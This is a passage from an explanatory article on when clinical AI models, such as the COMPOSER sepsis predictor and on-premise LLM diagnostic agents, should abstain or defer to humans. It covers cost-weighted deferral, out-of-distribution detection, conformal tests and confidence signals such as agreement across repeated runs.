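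Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, used this overlap in errors to save money. In a cascade, a small language model passes difficult questions to a large one, which may then abstain. Their method lets the small model abstain immediately when the large one would probably abstain too. On average over six benchmarks, this reduced costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, but increased abstentions by 4.1%. In the worked example, sending the third patient to the general model first and then to the human would cost 16 instead of 14.

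Sometimes the best option is to obtain the missing fact and run the local model again. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) points out that handing a case to a human can waste the model's information, which may be most useful when combined with the human's. Suppose a nurse can ask the third patient about her relatives at a cost of 5, and the answer reduces the local model's error rate to 2%. The total cost is then 7, half that of a full human review. This works only if someone knows which fact is missing.

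### Unequal errors

So far, all errors have counted equally, but missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm. The lowest risk at which a person would act implies how much worse they consider it. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. At exactly 20%, skipping the biopsy has a one in five chance of missing a cancer, and having it has a four in five chance of being unnecessary. If he is indifferent at that point, he must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

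Suppose a missed case of sepsis has a loss of 100 and a false alarm has a loss of 25. For a patient whose risk of sepsis is *r*, answering "well" has an expected loss of 100 × *r* and answering "ill" has an expected loss of 25 × (1 − *r*). If referral to a human has a loss of 10, and for simplicity the human makes no errors, the model should refer patients with a risk between 10% and 60%. If a false alarm also had a loss of 100, the range would be 10% to 90%.

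When a missed case costs more than a false alarm, confidence is a poor guide to when the model should refer, even if the recipient is perfect. At a risk of 20%, the model is 80% confident that the patient is well, but clearing the patient has an expected cost of 20, so it should refer. At a risk of 80%, it is equally confident that the patient is ill, and raising the alarm has an expected cost of only 5. To compare fallible recipients, the hospital needs each one's rates of missed cases and false alarms. In Kondadadi and Ortega's test, GPT-5-nano found 95% of the side effects and BioBERT found 88%, so GPT-5-nano would look better if misses cost more than false alarms.

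A hospital may also consider an algorithm's error worse than a doctor's, perhaps because it is harder to notice, but that alone may not justify human review. In the example, the local model's errors would have to be considered seven times as bad as the human's before the familiar patient should go to the human. Raghu and colleagues identified a group of images, 44% of the total, on which their network made no errors, so giving those images to doctors would not be justified however heavily the network's errors were penalized.

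### The cost of waiting

Human review takes time, and a patient with sepsis can get worse while she waits. Zellinger and Thomson count this delay as a cost by multiplying it by a price per unit of time. They suggest about $1 a minute for medical note-taking, roughly the value of the staff's time. When a patient is deteriorating, the price would have to reflect the medical harm of waiting and could be far higher.

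In the worked example, the human is the best choice for the third patient by a margin of 13. If waiting for the review does more harm than that, the general model becomes the best of the three options despite its 25% error rate. It may be better still to act provisionally while the review is under way. Doctors already do this with malaria. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that they may treat it even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy.

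The harm of waiting also changes with the patient's condition. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that withholding treatment does more harm when a patient is severely ill, so the probability of disease at which a doctor should treat can change from one day to the next. A hospital that assigns the same penalty to every human review will therefore make the wrong choice for some patients. A fixed penalty also assumes that a reviewer is available, which is often untrue.

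### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule depends on estimated error probabilities, which are least reliable for outside cases. Suppose the local model reports a 3% chance of error for the outside patient when the true figure is 30%. Its expected loss appears to be 3, so the rule assigns it the case, but the true expected loss is 30, compared with 12 for the general model. ClinicLLM's predicted risks were even further off at its smallest hospital, so a mistake of this size is realistic.

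Small mistakes in estimating the local model's error matter much less. The hospital would send the outside patient to the general model at any estimate above 12%, so it doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 20% or 40%. If a mistake changes the decision, the loss is the difference in expected cost between the chosen option and the best one, which is small when the two are nearly equal.

Fumera and colleagues proposed setting a separate confidence threshold for each possible answer as a partial remedy. If the model is overconfident when its answer is "well", the hospital can require more confidence for that answer. On images of English farmland, this gave higher accuracy than Chow's single threshold at the same rate of abstention. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test images, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust. The remedy would also not help much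 with outside patients, because a hospital would have to set the thresholds on its home population.

Poor confidence estimates can cancel out the benefit of having several recipients. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) built a system with a small language model, a larger one and a simulated human who was always right. They penalized an abstention a tenth as much as an error. On school science questions, having the larger model check the small model's answers made the system more cost-effective. On two sets of medical exam questions, none of their confidence estimation methods gave a clear benefit. The models had only 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, so current ones may well do better.

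A hospital that suspects a patient is an outside case can include that suspicion in the calculation. Let *q* be the probability that she resembles the outside patient in the table rather than the familiar one. The local model's expected loss is then 2 + 28*q*, and the general model's is 10 + 2*q*. The two are equal when *q* is about 31%, so the hospital should defer to the general model above that probability, well before it is sure that she is an outside case. But it needs a way to estimate *q* that does not rely on the local model's confidence.

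## Recognizing a patient from outside the local population

Out-of-distribution detection uses a patient's data, rather than the local model's confidence, to check whether she resembles the local population. The methods range from written rules to statistical tests. None of them directly gives *q*, the probability that she comes from outside that population, so a hospital also has to know how often its check is right.

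### Written limits and range checks

The simplest check is a list of patients the model is not meant for. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego that was restricted to adults in emergency departments and intensive care. The researchers excluded patients with no heart rate or blood pressure reading before predictions began, and those who stayed more than 21 days. They also warn that the model is not optimized for general wards.

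Such limits take a few lines of code, and staff can read and dispute them. A rule excluding pregnant women would have blocked the misleading sepsis score in the earlier example, but also good predictions like those on the Chicago obstetric wards. The limits cover only the groups that somebody thought of in advance.

A hospital can also compare each input with the range of values in the training data, which catches errors such as a temperature of 375 instead of 37.5. The model's confidence may not reveal these errors. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) multiplied one randomly chosen input in intensive-care records by up to 10,000, and most of their neural networks became more confident as the values became more extreme. A network divides possible patients into regions, such as "likely to die" and "likely to survive", which can extend far beyond the training data. An extreme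 value can place a patient deep inside one of these regions, where the network is confident.

Range checks can cover the whole population as well as single patients. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard that tracks the median of every COMPOSER input and compares it with limits from the training data. This could reveal that a laboratory has changed its units, but one unusual patient hardly changes a median. Checking inputs one at a time may also miss the pregnant woman, whose readings can be unusual only in combination.

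### Distance from familiar patients

To check whether a patient's combination of inputs is unusual, a hospital can measure how far she is from the patients in the training data. One option is her average distance to the ten most similar patients. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far she is from the average patient and accounts for inputs that tend to vary together, so a fast pulse counts as more unusual without a fever than with one. A third option uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. If the hospital trains the autoencoder only on its own patients, a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar combination.

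These methods can use the raw inputs or the prediction model's internal representation, the list of numbers a neural network calculates from the inputs before making its prediction.

Early results on medical records were discouraging. Ulmer and colleagues removed one group of patients at a time from Boston intensive-care data, trained models on the remaining patients to predict death, and tested whether various methods could detect patients from the missing group. The methods recognized newborns but failed on the other groups. They did barely better than guessing on emergency admissions, even though the models' AUROC for predicting death in that group was only 71% to 74%, compared with about 85% overall for most models. A hospital using these models would have received less accurate predictions for emergency patients without a reliable warning.

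Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, tested 24 methods on newer versions of the same Boston records and on eICU, a collection from many US hospitals. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen outside patient gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen home patient. The results in the last two columns come from the same type of neural network, trained to predict death.

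| Home population | Outside patients | Autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance | Network's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | eICU hospitals | 99.8% | 99.7% | 19.5% |
| eICU hospitals | Boston | 96.5% | 96.9% | 63.6% |
| Boston, cardiac intensive care | Other Boston units | 79.4% | 74.0% | 65.0% |
| eICU, white patients | Other ethnic groups | 55.1% | 58.4% | 51.3% |
| Boston, over 70 | Younger patients | 56.8% | 55.4% | 53.9% |
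| eICU, over 70 | Younger patients | 50.0% | 51.6% | 47.1% |

Distance methods were clearly better than confidence at recognizing patients from a different data source. In the first row, confidence was much worse than chance because the network was usually more confident about the outside patients. But no method worked well when the groups differed only in age or ethnicity. The researchers suggest this may be because such groups overlap heavily. A patient of 68 can have the same readings as one of 72, and if the model predicts equally well for both, missing the difference does no harm.

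Sometimes the difference between a patient and the local population matters, but the network has not learned it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its internal representations of dogs and cats overlapped because nothing in its training had required it to separate them, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. If a sepsis network is trained on almost no septic pregnant women, its training likewise does little to make it represent pregnancy. Its internal representation of a pregnant patient could look ordinary even if her chart states that she is pregnant.

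This is a reason to measure distance on the raw inputs too, but irrelevant inputs can then hide the relevant ones. Li and colleagues found a similar problem inside image networks. Keeping only the most useful dimensions of the representation raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best dimensions for detecting one kind of outside image were worse for others, and a hospital does not know in advance which kind of outside patient will arrive.

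It therefore has to test detectors on its own data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) offers a set of practical tests for this. How well a detector works also depends on the type of prediction. *CURE-OOD* (2026) reports that common detectors designed for classification can fail when a model predicts cancer survival from CT scans made with different scanner settings.

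### From distance to a conformal test

A distance has no natural cut-off. Conformal prediction provides one by comparing the new patient with a calibration set, which consists of known patients from the home population whom the hospital kept out of training. The hospital calculates the same unusualness score for all of them and turns her rank into a p-value. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for this purpose is:

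*p* = (1 + number of calibration patients at least as unusual as the new one) / (number of calibration patients + 1)

Suppose there are 99 calibration patients, and only 1 is at least as unusual as the pregnant woman. Then *p* = (1 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.02. With a limit of 0.05, she fails the test and the model abstains. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the new patient as a member of the group. It also prevents the test from rejecting anyone when the calibration set is very small. With 18 patients, for example, the lowest possible p-value is 1/19, or about 0.053, which is above the limit.

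The test assumes that the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that their order of arrival doesn't affect the probabilities. Under this assumption, if she comes from the home population, she is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance of wrongly rejecting her is at most 5%. This holds for any unusualness score, as long as the hospital didn't use the calibration patients to develop it.

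The guarantee limits only how often the test rejects home patients. It does not ensure that the test catches outside patients, and with a poor score it might catch only about 5% of them. The limit is also an average over possible calibration sets. Because a hospital compares every new patient with the same set, an unlucky set could cause too many rejections for as long as it remains in use. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) presents a version with a stronger guarantee for the particular calibration set a hospital has.

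A p-value of 0.02 also doesn't mean that the woman has a 98% chance of being an outside case. To estimate *q*, the hospital needs to know how common outside cases are and how many of them the test detects. In the earlier example, 5% of patients were outside cases. A test that rejected 5% of home patients and 60% of outside patients would reject 7.75% of all patients, and 39% of those would be outside cases. That is above the 31% at which deferring to the general model became worthwhile.

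If the test detected only 15% of outside patients, however, only 14% of the patients it rejected would be outside cases, and the local model should still answer. A method that barely separates two groups, like those in the lower rows of the table, could easily perform this poorly. A valid p-value is therefore not enough to justify deferral.

### How COMPOSER rejects a case

COMPOSER is a working sepsis model with a built-in conformal test. Every hour, it uses 40 clinical variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and age, to predict whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next 4 to 48 hours. It has three modules.

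The first gives old measurements less weight. It multiplies each standardized value by 2 × (1 − 1/(1 + *e*^(−*α*²*δ*/24))), where *δ* is the number of hours since the measurement and *α* is a number learned separately for each variable. A new result has a weight of 1, which falls towards 0 as the result ages. When *α* is 1, its value at the start of training, a day-old result has a weight of 0.54. An encoder network then condenses the inputs into an internal representation. Shashikumar and colleagues wanted to stop the network from using how often a patient is tested, because test frequency depends on a hospital's routines as well as on how ill the patient is.

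The second module compares this representation with two conformal sets, one of septic examples and one of non-septic examples. It scores how unusual the case is using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The module calculates a p-value against each set and accepts the case if either is above 0.05. Otherwise, COMPOSER reports "indeterminate". Using two sets let the researchers control rejections of septic and non-septic cases separately. With one set made up mostly of non-septic patients, the test might have rejected many septic patients because their illness made them look unusual.

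For accepted cases, the third module calculates a sepsis risk between 0 and 1.

COMPOSER's 0.05 limit does not guarantee that the model rejects at most 5% of home patients, as a conformal limit usually would. The researchers left the +1 terms out of the p-value formula. They also chose both comparison sets from the training data, using the cut-offs for missing data and prediction error that gave the best results, with extra weight on avoiding missed sepsis. The test therefore measures resemblance to selected examples with fairly complete data and good predictions, which may be more useful than resemblance to the home population as a whole.

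### What COMPOSER's rejections achieved

Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER on 515,720 patients in six cohorts from the UC San Diego and Emory University health systems. The model accepted 75% to 86% of its hourly prediction windows. In intensive care, it rejected 24.6% to 27.8% of non-septic windows and 12.4% to 13.9% of septic ones. In emergency departments, it rejected 13.6% to 16.1% of non-septic windows and 6.5% to 9.9% of septic ones.

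COMPOSER reassesses a rejected patient an hour later, so few septic patients went without a score throughout. In the median cohort, it rejected every septic window for 1.1% of septic patients.

COMPOSER, a sepsis-prediction model, was trained on San Diego patients and then tested unchanged at Emory, which makes its results there encouraging. In Emory's intensive-care units, it produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. In the emergency departments, the rate was 0.038, compared with 0.172 for the simpler network.

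However, the reduction in false alarms can't all be credited to abstention. The simpler network lacked both the conformal test and the module that gives old measurements less weight. In intensive care, COMPOSER produced 0.253 fewer false alarms per patient-hour than the simpler network and abstained on at most about 28% of hours. For abstention alone to explain the difference, the simpler network would have had to raise a false alarm in nearly every hour that COMPOSER rejected. A fairer test would compare COMPOSER with and without its conformal module.

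The size of the reduction is also hard to reconcile with the share of alarms that were correct, which was almost the same for both models (24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the simpler network). If the simpler network raised about seven times as many false alarms, it would have needed more than six times as many true alarms to reach 23.0%. That seems impossible, because COMPOSER already detected 79% of septic windows. The two measures may count alarms differently.

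Shashikumar and colleagues also acknowledged that it was unclear how staff should treat an "indeterminate" result differently from a low score. They suggested separating out cases with a lot of missing data, for which staff could order more tests. In the terms used here, COMPOSER abstains but does not defer, because it does not send the case to anyone in particular. A later system, COMPOSER-LLM, adds a language model that reads clinical notes when the sepsis prediction is uncertain.

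### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

In December 2022, UC San Diego began using COMPOSER in two emergency departments. When nurses opened the chart of a patient with a high score, they saw an alert and could reply that they suspected no infection, that treatment was already in progress, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 septic patients from the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it.

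After the launch, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital. A statistical model of earlier trends, adjusted for factors such as age, illness and season, predicted 11.4%, with a 95% interval of 9.8% to 13.0%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points amounts to about 22 fewer deaths. Staff also completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

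Much of the estimated reduction in deaths comes from the statistical model's prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The observed death rate fell by only 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3% before the launch. Both departments started using COMPOSER at the same time, so there was no comparison group to check the prediction against. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, add that staff may have behaved differently because they knew they were being observed.

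Even if the whole reduction is real, we can't tell from the study how much of it came from abstention. The hospitals introduced the alerts along with staff training and regular feedback, after doctors reviewed the model's output and the team adjusted the algorithm. Boussina and colleagues compared this package with ordinary care. They gave no results for indeterminate patients. Those patients presumably triggered no alert, since an alert required a score above the threshold, so a nurse may not have known that the model had abstained.

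The study also included only patients who turned out to have sepsis, so it did not measure the main expected benefit of abstention, which is fewer false alarms for patients without sepsis.

### Unusual patients whom the model predicts well

A detector can correctly identify a patient as an outsider even when the model's prediction for that patient needs no correction. Ulmer and colleagues found that the Boston and eICU records hardly overlapped, yet models trained on either set to predict death also worked well on the other.

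Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, measured this problem on 14 data tables, most of them not clinical. A good detector had to accept familiar categories from a new source, such as a new person or a later period, and reject categories missing from the training examples. But 13 of 14 detectors scored familiar categories as more unusual when they came from new sources. On one table of gesture data, the model's median confidence was 98% for familiar categories from familiar sources, 76% for an unknown category, and 51% for familiar categories from new sources. A confidence cut-off on that table would reject familiar categories from new sources before it rejected the unknown category.

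Random test splits hide this, because the same people appear in both the training and test data. On six tables, random splits raised the detectors' AUROC by 5 to 16 points. A hospital should instead test its detector on whole wards or periods that it left out of training.

Wu and colleagues used the same idea to improve detection. They left out one group at a time, scored how unusual its members looked compared with the rest, and used these scores as the reference for new cases. A new case then counts as unusual only if it differs from the known groups more than they normally differ from each other. The method had an average AUROC of 81.8%, compared with 74.4% for a nearest-neighbor distance tuned for the same purpose. It was designed for models that read labeled examples each time they make a prediction. In a related test, new sources caused fewer problems for two conventionally trained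 models, so an ordinary sepsis model might gain less from the method.

Still, predictions tend to be worse for unusual patients. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) studied 10,693 patients who received a new heart valve at five Dutch hospitals. They trained a model on four hospitals to predict death within 30 days and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each hospital. They also used an autoencoder to measure how unfamiliar each patient was. At every hospital, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, was markedly worse for patients who were more unfamiliar than 90% of those in the training hospitals.

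Part of this may reflect a higher death rate among unusual patients, because the Brier score tends to rise when a rare outcome becomes more common. But the AUROC also differed between the two groups. At one hospital, the error rose slowly across most of the range and then sharply for the most unfamiliar tenth of patients. A cut-off set where errors start to rise would make more sense there than one chosen only to reject 5% of home patients.

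### Shifts that leave no trace in the inputs

A check that uses only the inputs can't detect some changes. In an extreme example, three definitions of sepsis at Mass General Brigham gave very different case counts for the same encounters, yet every distance and p-value would be the same whichever definition the hospital used. Similarly, if a new treatment protocol leads doctors to give antibiotics earlier, patients may arrive with the same readings as before but develop sepsis less often.

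One of the Dutch hospitals may have had a hidden difference of this kind. Its death rate was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% at the other four. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues weighted its patients to match the others' recorded characteristics, the rate rose only to 2.8%, and the model still did worse there than in its original test. Patients with the same recorded characteristics may therefore have had a different risk of death at that hospital. But only about 45 of its patients died, so chance could also explain the gap.

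Conformal methods for changing populations have the same limitation. Besides testing whether a patient fits, conformal prediction can produce a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For sepsis, the set might be "ill", "well" or both, and both would be a reason to defer. The 95% guarantee requires exchangeability, which fails when the mix of patients changes. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each calibration patient in proportion to how common such patients are in the new population relative to the old one.

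Suppose pregnant women make up 1% of the calibration set but 20% of patients at a new hospital. Each pregnant patient in the calibration set gets a weight of 20, and each of the others gets about 0.8. If the set has 1,000 patients, the 10 pregnant women account for a fifth of the total weight, so the result depends heavily on them. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) has a similar example with a weight of about 21, in which some error bounds are as loose as they would be with a calibration set 21 times smaller.

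Weighting also needs some overlap between the two populations, as *KMM-CP* (2026) explains. If the calibration set includes no pregnant women, weighting cannot make it represent them. The exact guarantee assumes that the hospital knows the correct weights, but it usually has to estimate them. The method also assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome has not changed, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

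That last assumption can hold or fail depending on what the hospital records. If pregnancy is one of the inputs, a pregnant woman with a given set of readings may have the same risk of sepsis at both hospitals, and weighting can correct for one hospital having more such women. If pregnancy is not recorded, patients with the same readings will have a different average risk at the hospital with more pregnant patients, and no weighting based on those readings can correct for the difference.

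A valid 95% coverage guarantee holds only on average, so coverage could be much lower for a small group. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore examines how conclusions about a conformal method depend on which patient groups are audited.

A hospital needs data on patient outcomes to detect a shift that leaves the model's inputs unchanged. The UC San Diego team checks every two weeks how many sepsis cases COMPOSER detects and how many of its alarms are correct. These checks can reveal a change only after it has affected some patients, whereas someone who knows that a new protocol starts on Monday can restrict the model before then.

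## Recognizing an unreliable answer in a familiar-looking case

A model can give a wrong answer about a patient who closely resembles those in its training data. The input checks described so far, such as COMPOSER's conformal test, will accept her because nothing about her is unusual, so the hospital also needs a way to judge the model's answer.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from diagnostic agents, language models that question a patient, order tests and make a diagnosis. Two studies from 2026 ran such agents on-premise, on computers the hospital controls, so that records never leave it. Both teams used general models without training them on a hospital's records, so the agents were not locally specialized. The patients were simulations based on real records or published cases. A hospital could apply the same methods to a model it had tuned itself, but neither study tested that.

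### Four signals

Token probability is the signal that takes the least computation to obtain. A language model calculates a probability for each token it writes. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) took the geometric mean of these probabilities over the tokens in the diagnosis. If a diagnosis has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, the score is the cube root of 0.72, or about 0.90. The weakness of this score is that it measures how predictable the diagnosis is given everything the model has already written. If the model has already concluded in its reasoning that the patient has pneumonia, "pneumonia" is a very likely next word even if that conclusion is wrong.

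Another option is to ask the model how confident it is, as a number between 0 and 1. The diagnostic agent Decision2Care does this once, after a single work-up (*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, 2026). But models tend to repeat a few high numbers. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a small model asked to rate the evidence for a diagnosis this way answered 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases. A hospital that wanted to accept the top-scoring half would have had to choose among tied cases at random. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues) found that even accurate models often fail to abstain when uncertain, although giving them an explicit option to abstain helps.

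Measuring agreement across repeated runs does not require the agent to state its confidence. The agent repeats the whole consultation several times, with some randomness in what it writes, so it may ask different questions and order different tests. Software then converts each final diagnosis into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the similarity between every pair (ten pairs for five runs). A score near 1 means the agent reached much the same diagnosis each time, even if the wording varied.

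The fourth signal is a separate rating of whether the evidence is sufficient to support a diagnosis. A model rates the history and test results without seeing the proposed diagnosis or its explanation, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't influence the rating.

### Keeping the cases on which five runs agree

The main test in Zhang and colleagues' study (*Nature Medicine*, September 2026) used 551 emergency cases from the Boston records, covering seven conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. One language model played the patient and another played the doctor, which had up to ten turns to ask questions and request examinations, blood tests and imaging reports.

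The best on-premise model was right on 90.0% of cases, and the cloud-based GPT-5.2 was right on 90.7%. The team ran its main tests of confidence on GLM-4.5-Air, a slightly weaker on-premise model. Agreement among its five diagnoses separated correct from incorrect cases with an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.792 for a count of hedging words such as "may" and "possible" in its reasoning, and 0.747 for token probability.

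The researchers then kept only the 272 of 551 cases (49.4%) with an agreement score of at least 0.90. The agent was right on 98.9% of these, with three errors. It deferred the other 279 cases, which included 49 errors, so a doctor reviewing them would have found the agent's diagnosis correct in 230, or 82%. The strictest token-probability threshold they reported kept only 22.5% of cases, yet accuracy on those was lower, at 97.6%.

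More runs made the filter stricter. At the same threshold, the filter let through seven errors with three runs. With ten runs, it let through one and kept 46.3% of cases. More runs also take more computing time, since five runs use about five times as many tokens as one.

Agreement also tracked accuracy better than token probability did when the researchers removed the simulated patient's history. Without that history, the patient model had to invent its answers, and the agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Agreement fell sharply too, while token probability changed much less. For pneumonia, token probability rose as accuracy fell, so a hospital with a fixed token-probability threshold might have accepted more pneumonia diagnoses just as they became less reliable.

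The 98.9% figure may be slightly optimistic for new patients, because the researchers compared several thresholds on the same cases they used to report accuracy. However, some of the answers recorded as errors were probably correct. In one case, the agent repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis (inflammation of a small piece of fat on the bowel), which matched the radiology report. The hospital's coding system had no code for that condition, so the record listed diverticulitis instead.

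The meaning of a 0.90 threshold also depends on the software used to compare the diagnoses. When the team used different software, the share of cases scoring at least 0.85 rose from 62.6% to 73.9%, but accuracy did not improve. Each hospital has to set its own threshold, and reset it after changing the model or the comparison software.

### Scoring the evidence with the diagnosis hidden

Qiu and colleagues, most of them at West China Hospital in Chengdu, wanted a signal from a single run that was as useful as agreement across five runs. Their agent used Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters that can run on one modest machine.

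When the agent is ready to submit a diagnosis, software removes the diagnosis and the reasoning behind it, leaving the complaint, the conversation with the patient, and the examination, laboratory and imaging results. The same model then reads this material and rates how sufficient it is on a five-level scale, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The software reads the raw score, *ℓ*, that the model gives each level instead of having the model write an answer.

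A model may favor one option whatever it has read, so the software also measures the raw scores when the evidence is blank or a meaningless placeholder. It subtracts the average of these, *b*, and converts the results into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*ℓ*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*ℓ*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ)

The evidence score is the average level, weighted by these probabilities:

*S* = 0 × *p*₁ + 0.25 × *p*₂ + 0.5 × *p*₃ + 0.75 × *p*₄ + 1 × *p*₅

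If the five probabilities are 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60, the score is 0.85. Because the probabilities can take any value, ties disappeared, and each of the 551 Boston emergency cases had a different score. Reading the score took about 0.7 seconds of computing time per case, compared with about four minutes for a consultation.

The small model was right on 84.0% of those cases. In the half with the highest evidence scores, it was right on 98.91% (3 errors in 276 cases), the same as in the half with the highest five-run agreement. The half with the highest token probability contained 28 errors. Accepting cases at 95% accuracy or better took 1.34 consultations per correct diagnosis accepted with the evidence score, and 6.84 with five-run agreement.

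These were common acute conditions at one hospital. The team also tested the agent on 599 patients with abdominal pain from the same records and on 274 cases from VivaBench, a collection of published case reports from many specialties. They also tested it on 181 patients at West China Hospital who had one of two liver cancers, hepatocellular carcinoma or the rarer intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma. For these patients, the model read the records without a conversation.

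| Cases | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on the top half by evidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Common acute conditions | 84.03% | 98.91% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 81.47% | 96.67% |
| Cross-specialty case reports | 48.18% | 55.47% |
| Liver cancer, full records | 92.27% | 98.90% |
| Liver cancer, radiologists' conclusions removed | 86.19% | 94.51% |
| Liver cancer, no imaging | 79.01% | 84.62% |

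The cross-specialty result shows that a good confidence signal can't make up for a weak diagnostician. When stronger models conducted the consultations and the small model still judged the evidence, accuracy in the top half rose to 81.02% with a 27-billion-parameter model and 86.13% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In separate tests on the acute cases, using a larger model to judge the evidence did not clearly help. None of these models is among the strongest now available, so better ones may do well on the same cases.

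The liver results are less impressive than they look. Of the 181 patients, 156 had hepatocellular carcinoma, so always giving that diagnosis would have been right 86% of the time. Without imaging, the model was less accurate than that, even in its top half. With full records, every case in the top half was hepatocellular carcinoma, and a simple search for cancer terms in the radiology reports matched the model's overall accuracy. The model probably relied heavily on conclusions a radiologist had already written down.

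Accepting the top half can also let through poorly supported diagnoses. If the imaging is missing for every patient, every evidence score could fall, but a hospital that set its threshold on those records would still accept half the cases. The hospital can use the ranking to find the better-supported diagnoses, but it needs another test to decide whether they are good enough.

### Why repeated runs fix some errors and repeat others

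One of the abdominal-pain patients had gallstones and acute cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder. Her ultrasound was ambiguous, with a little fluid around the gallbladder but no thickening of its wall. In the first run, the agent diagnosed biliary colic, which is pain from gallstones without inflammation. In the other four runs, with the same ultrasound findings, it correctly diagnosed acute cholecystitis.

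This is an unstable error, and a vote among the runs corrects it. If each run has an 80% chance of being right and the runs are independent, at least three of five will be right 94% of the time. For the abdominal-pain cases, ranking by agreement and using the consensus diagnosis raised accuracy in the top half from 96.67% to 99.00%.

The evidence score couldn't have caught the mistake, because the judge doesn't see the diagnosis and so can't detect when it doesn't fit the evidence. The score was 0.853 in the first run, high enough for acceptance. That score was arguably correct, since the evidence did support a diagnosis, but the agent had misinterpreted the evidence.

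Voting fails when most runs are wrong. If each run has a 20% chance of being right, at least three of five will be right just 6% of the time. The result in the other 94% of cases depends on whether the wrong answers agree.

On the cross-specialty cases, repeated runs often disagreed when they were wrong. Of 225 cases with five complete runs, the agent was wrong every time on 31, and on 23 of those it gave five different diagnoses. One patient had tuberculosis of the central nervous system. In three runs, the agent found a positive tuberculosis test in the spinal fluid but still diagnosed something else, and something different each time. In the other two, it never ordered the test and diagnosed a stroke. Repeating the runs can't produce the right answer in such a case, but the disagreement is a reason to defer. Even in the half of cases where the runs agreed most, accuracy was only 63.11%.

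Stable errors, which repeat across runs, are more dangerous because the agreement makes them look reliable. In the liver cases without imaging, several patients had high evidence scores but got the same wrong diagnosis in repeated runs because every run used the same incomplete record. Zhang and colleagues found stable errors even when the important evidence was available. Their agent repeatedly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. It had settled on a familiar explanation and given too little weight to the evidence against it.

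A model can give consistent answers that are mostly wrong. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Mistral Medium 3.1 gave almost the same answers each time it examined a set of hand X-rays for fractures, with an agreement score (kappa) of 0.88 out of 1, but its accuracy was about 38%.

When a model repeats the same error across runs, correcting it requires something those runs lacked, such as a new test, a model with different knowledge, or a person who can examine the patient. Running the same model on the same record again will mostly add to the false confidence.

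### Testing whether the accepted half is good enough

Qiu and colleagues use a statistical test to decide whether an agent may give any diagnoses without review. The hospital first collects local cases with known diagnoses, 300 in the main example. It ranks them by evidence score and sets the threshold so that half are accepted. Then it counts how many of the 150 accepted diagnoses are right.

An observed accuracy of 95% would not be enough to show that the true accuracy is at least 95%, because the hospital may have had a lucky sample. The test therefore uses the one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate that allows for the number of cases. If *m* is the number accepted, *p* the share that are correct and *z* is 1.645, the bound is:

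[*p* + *z*²/2*m* − *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m* + *z*²/4*m*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*m*)

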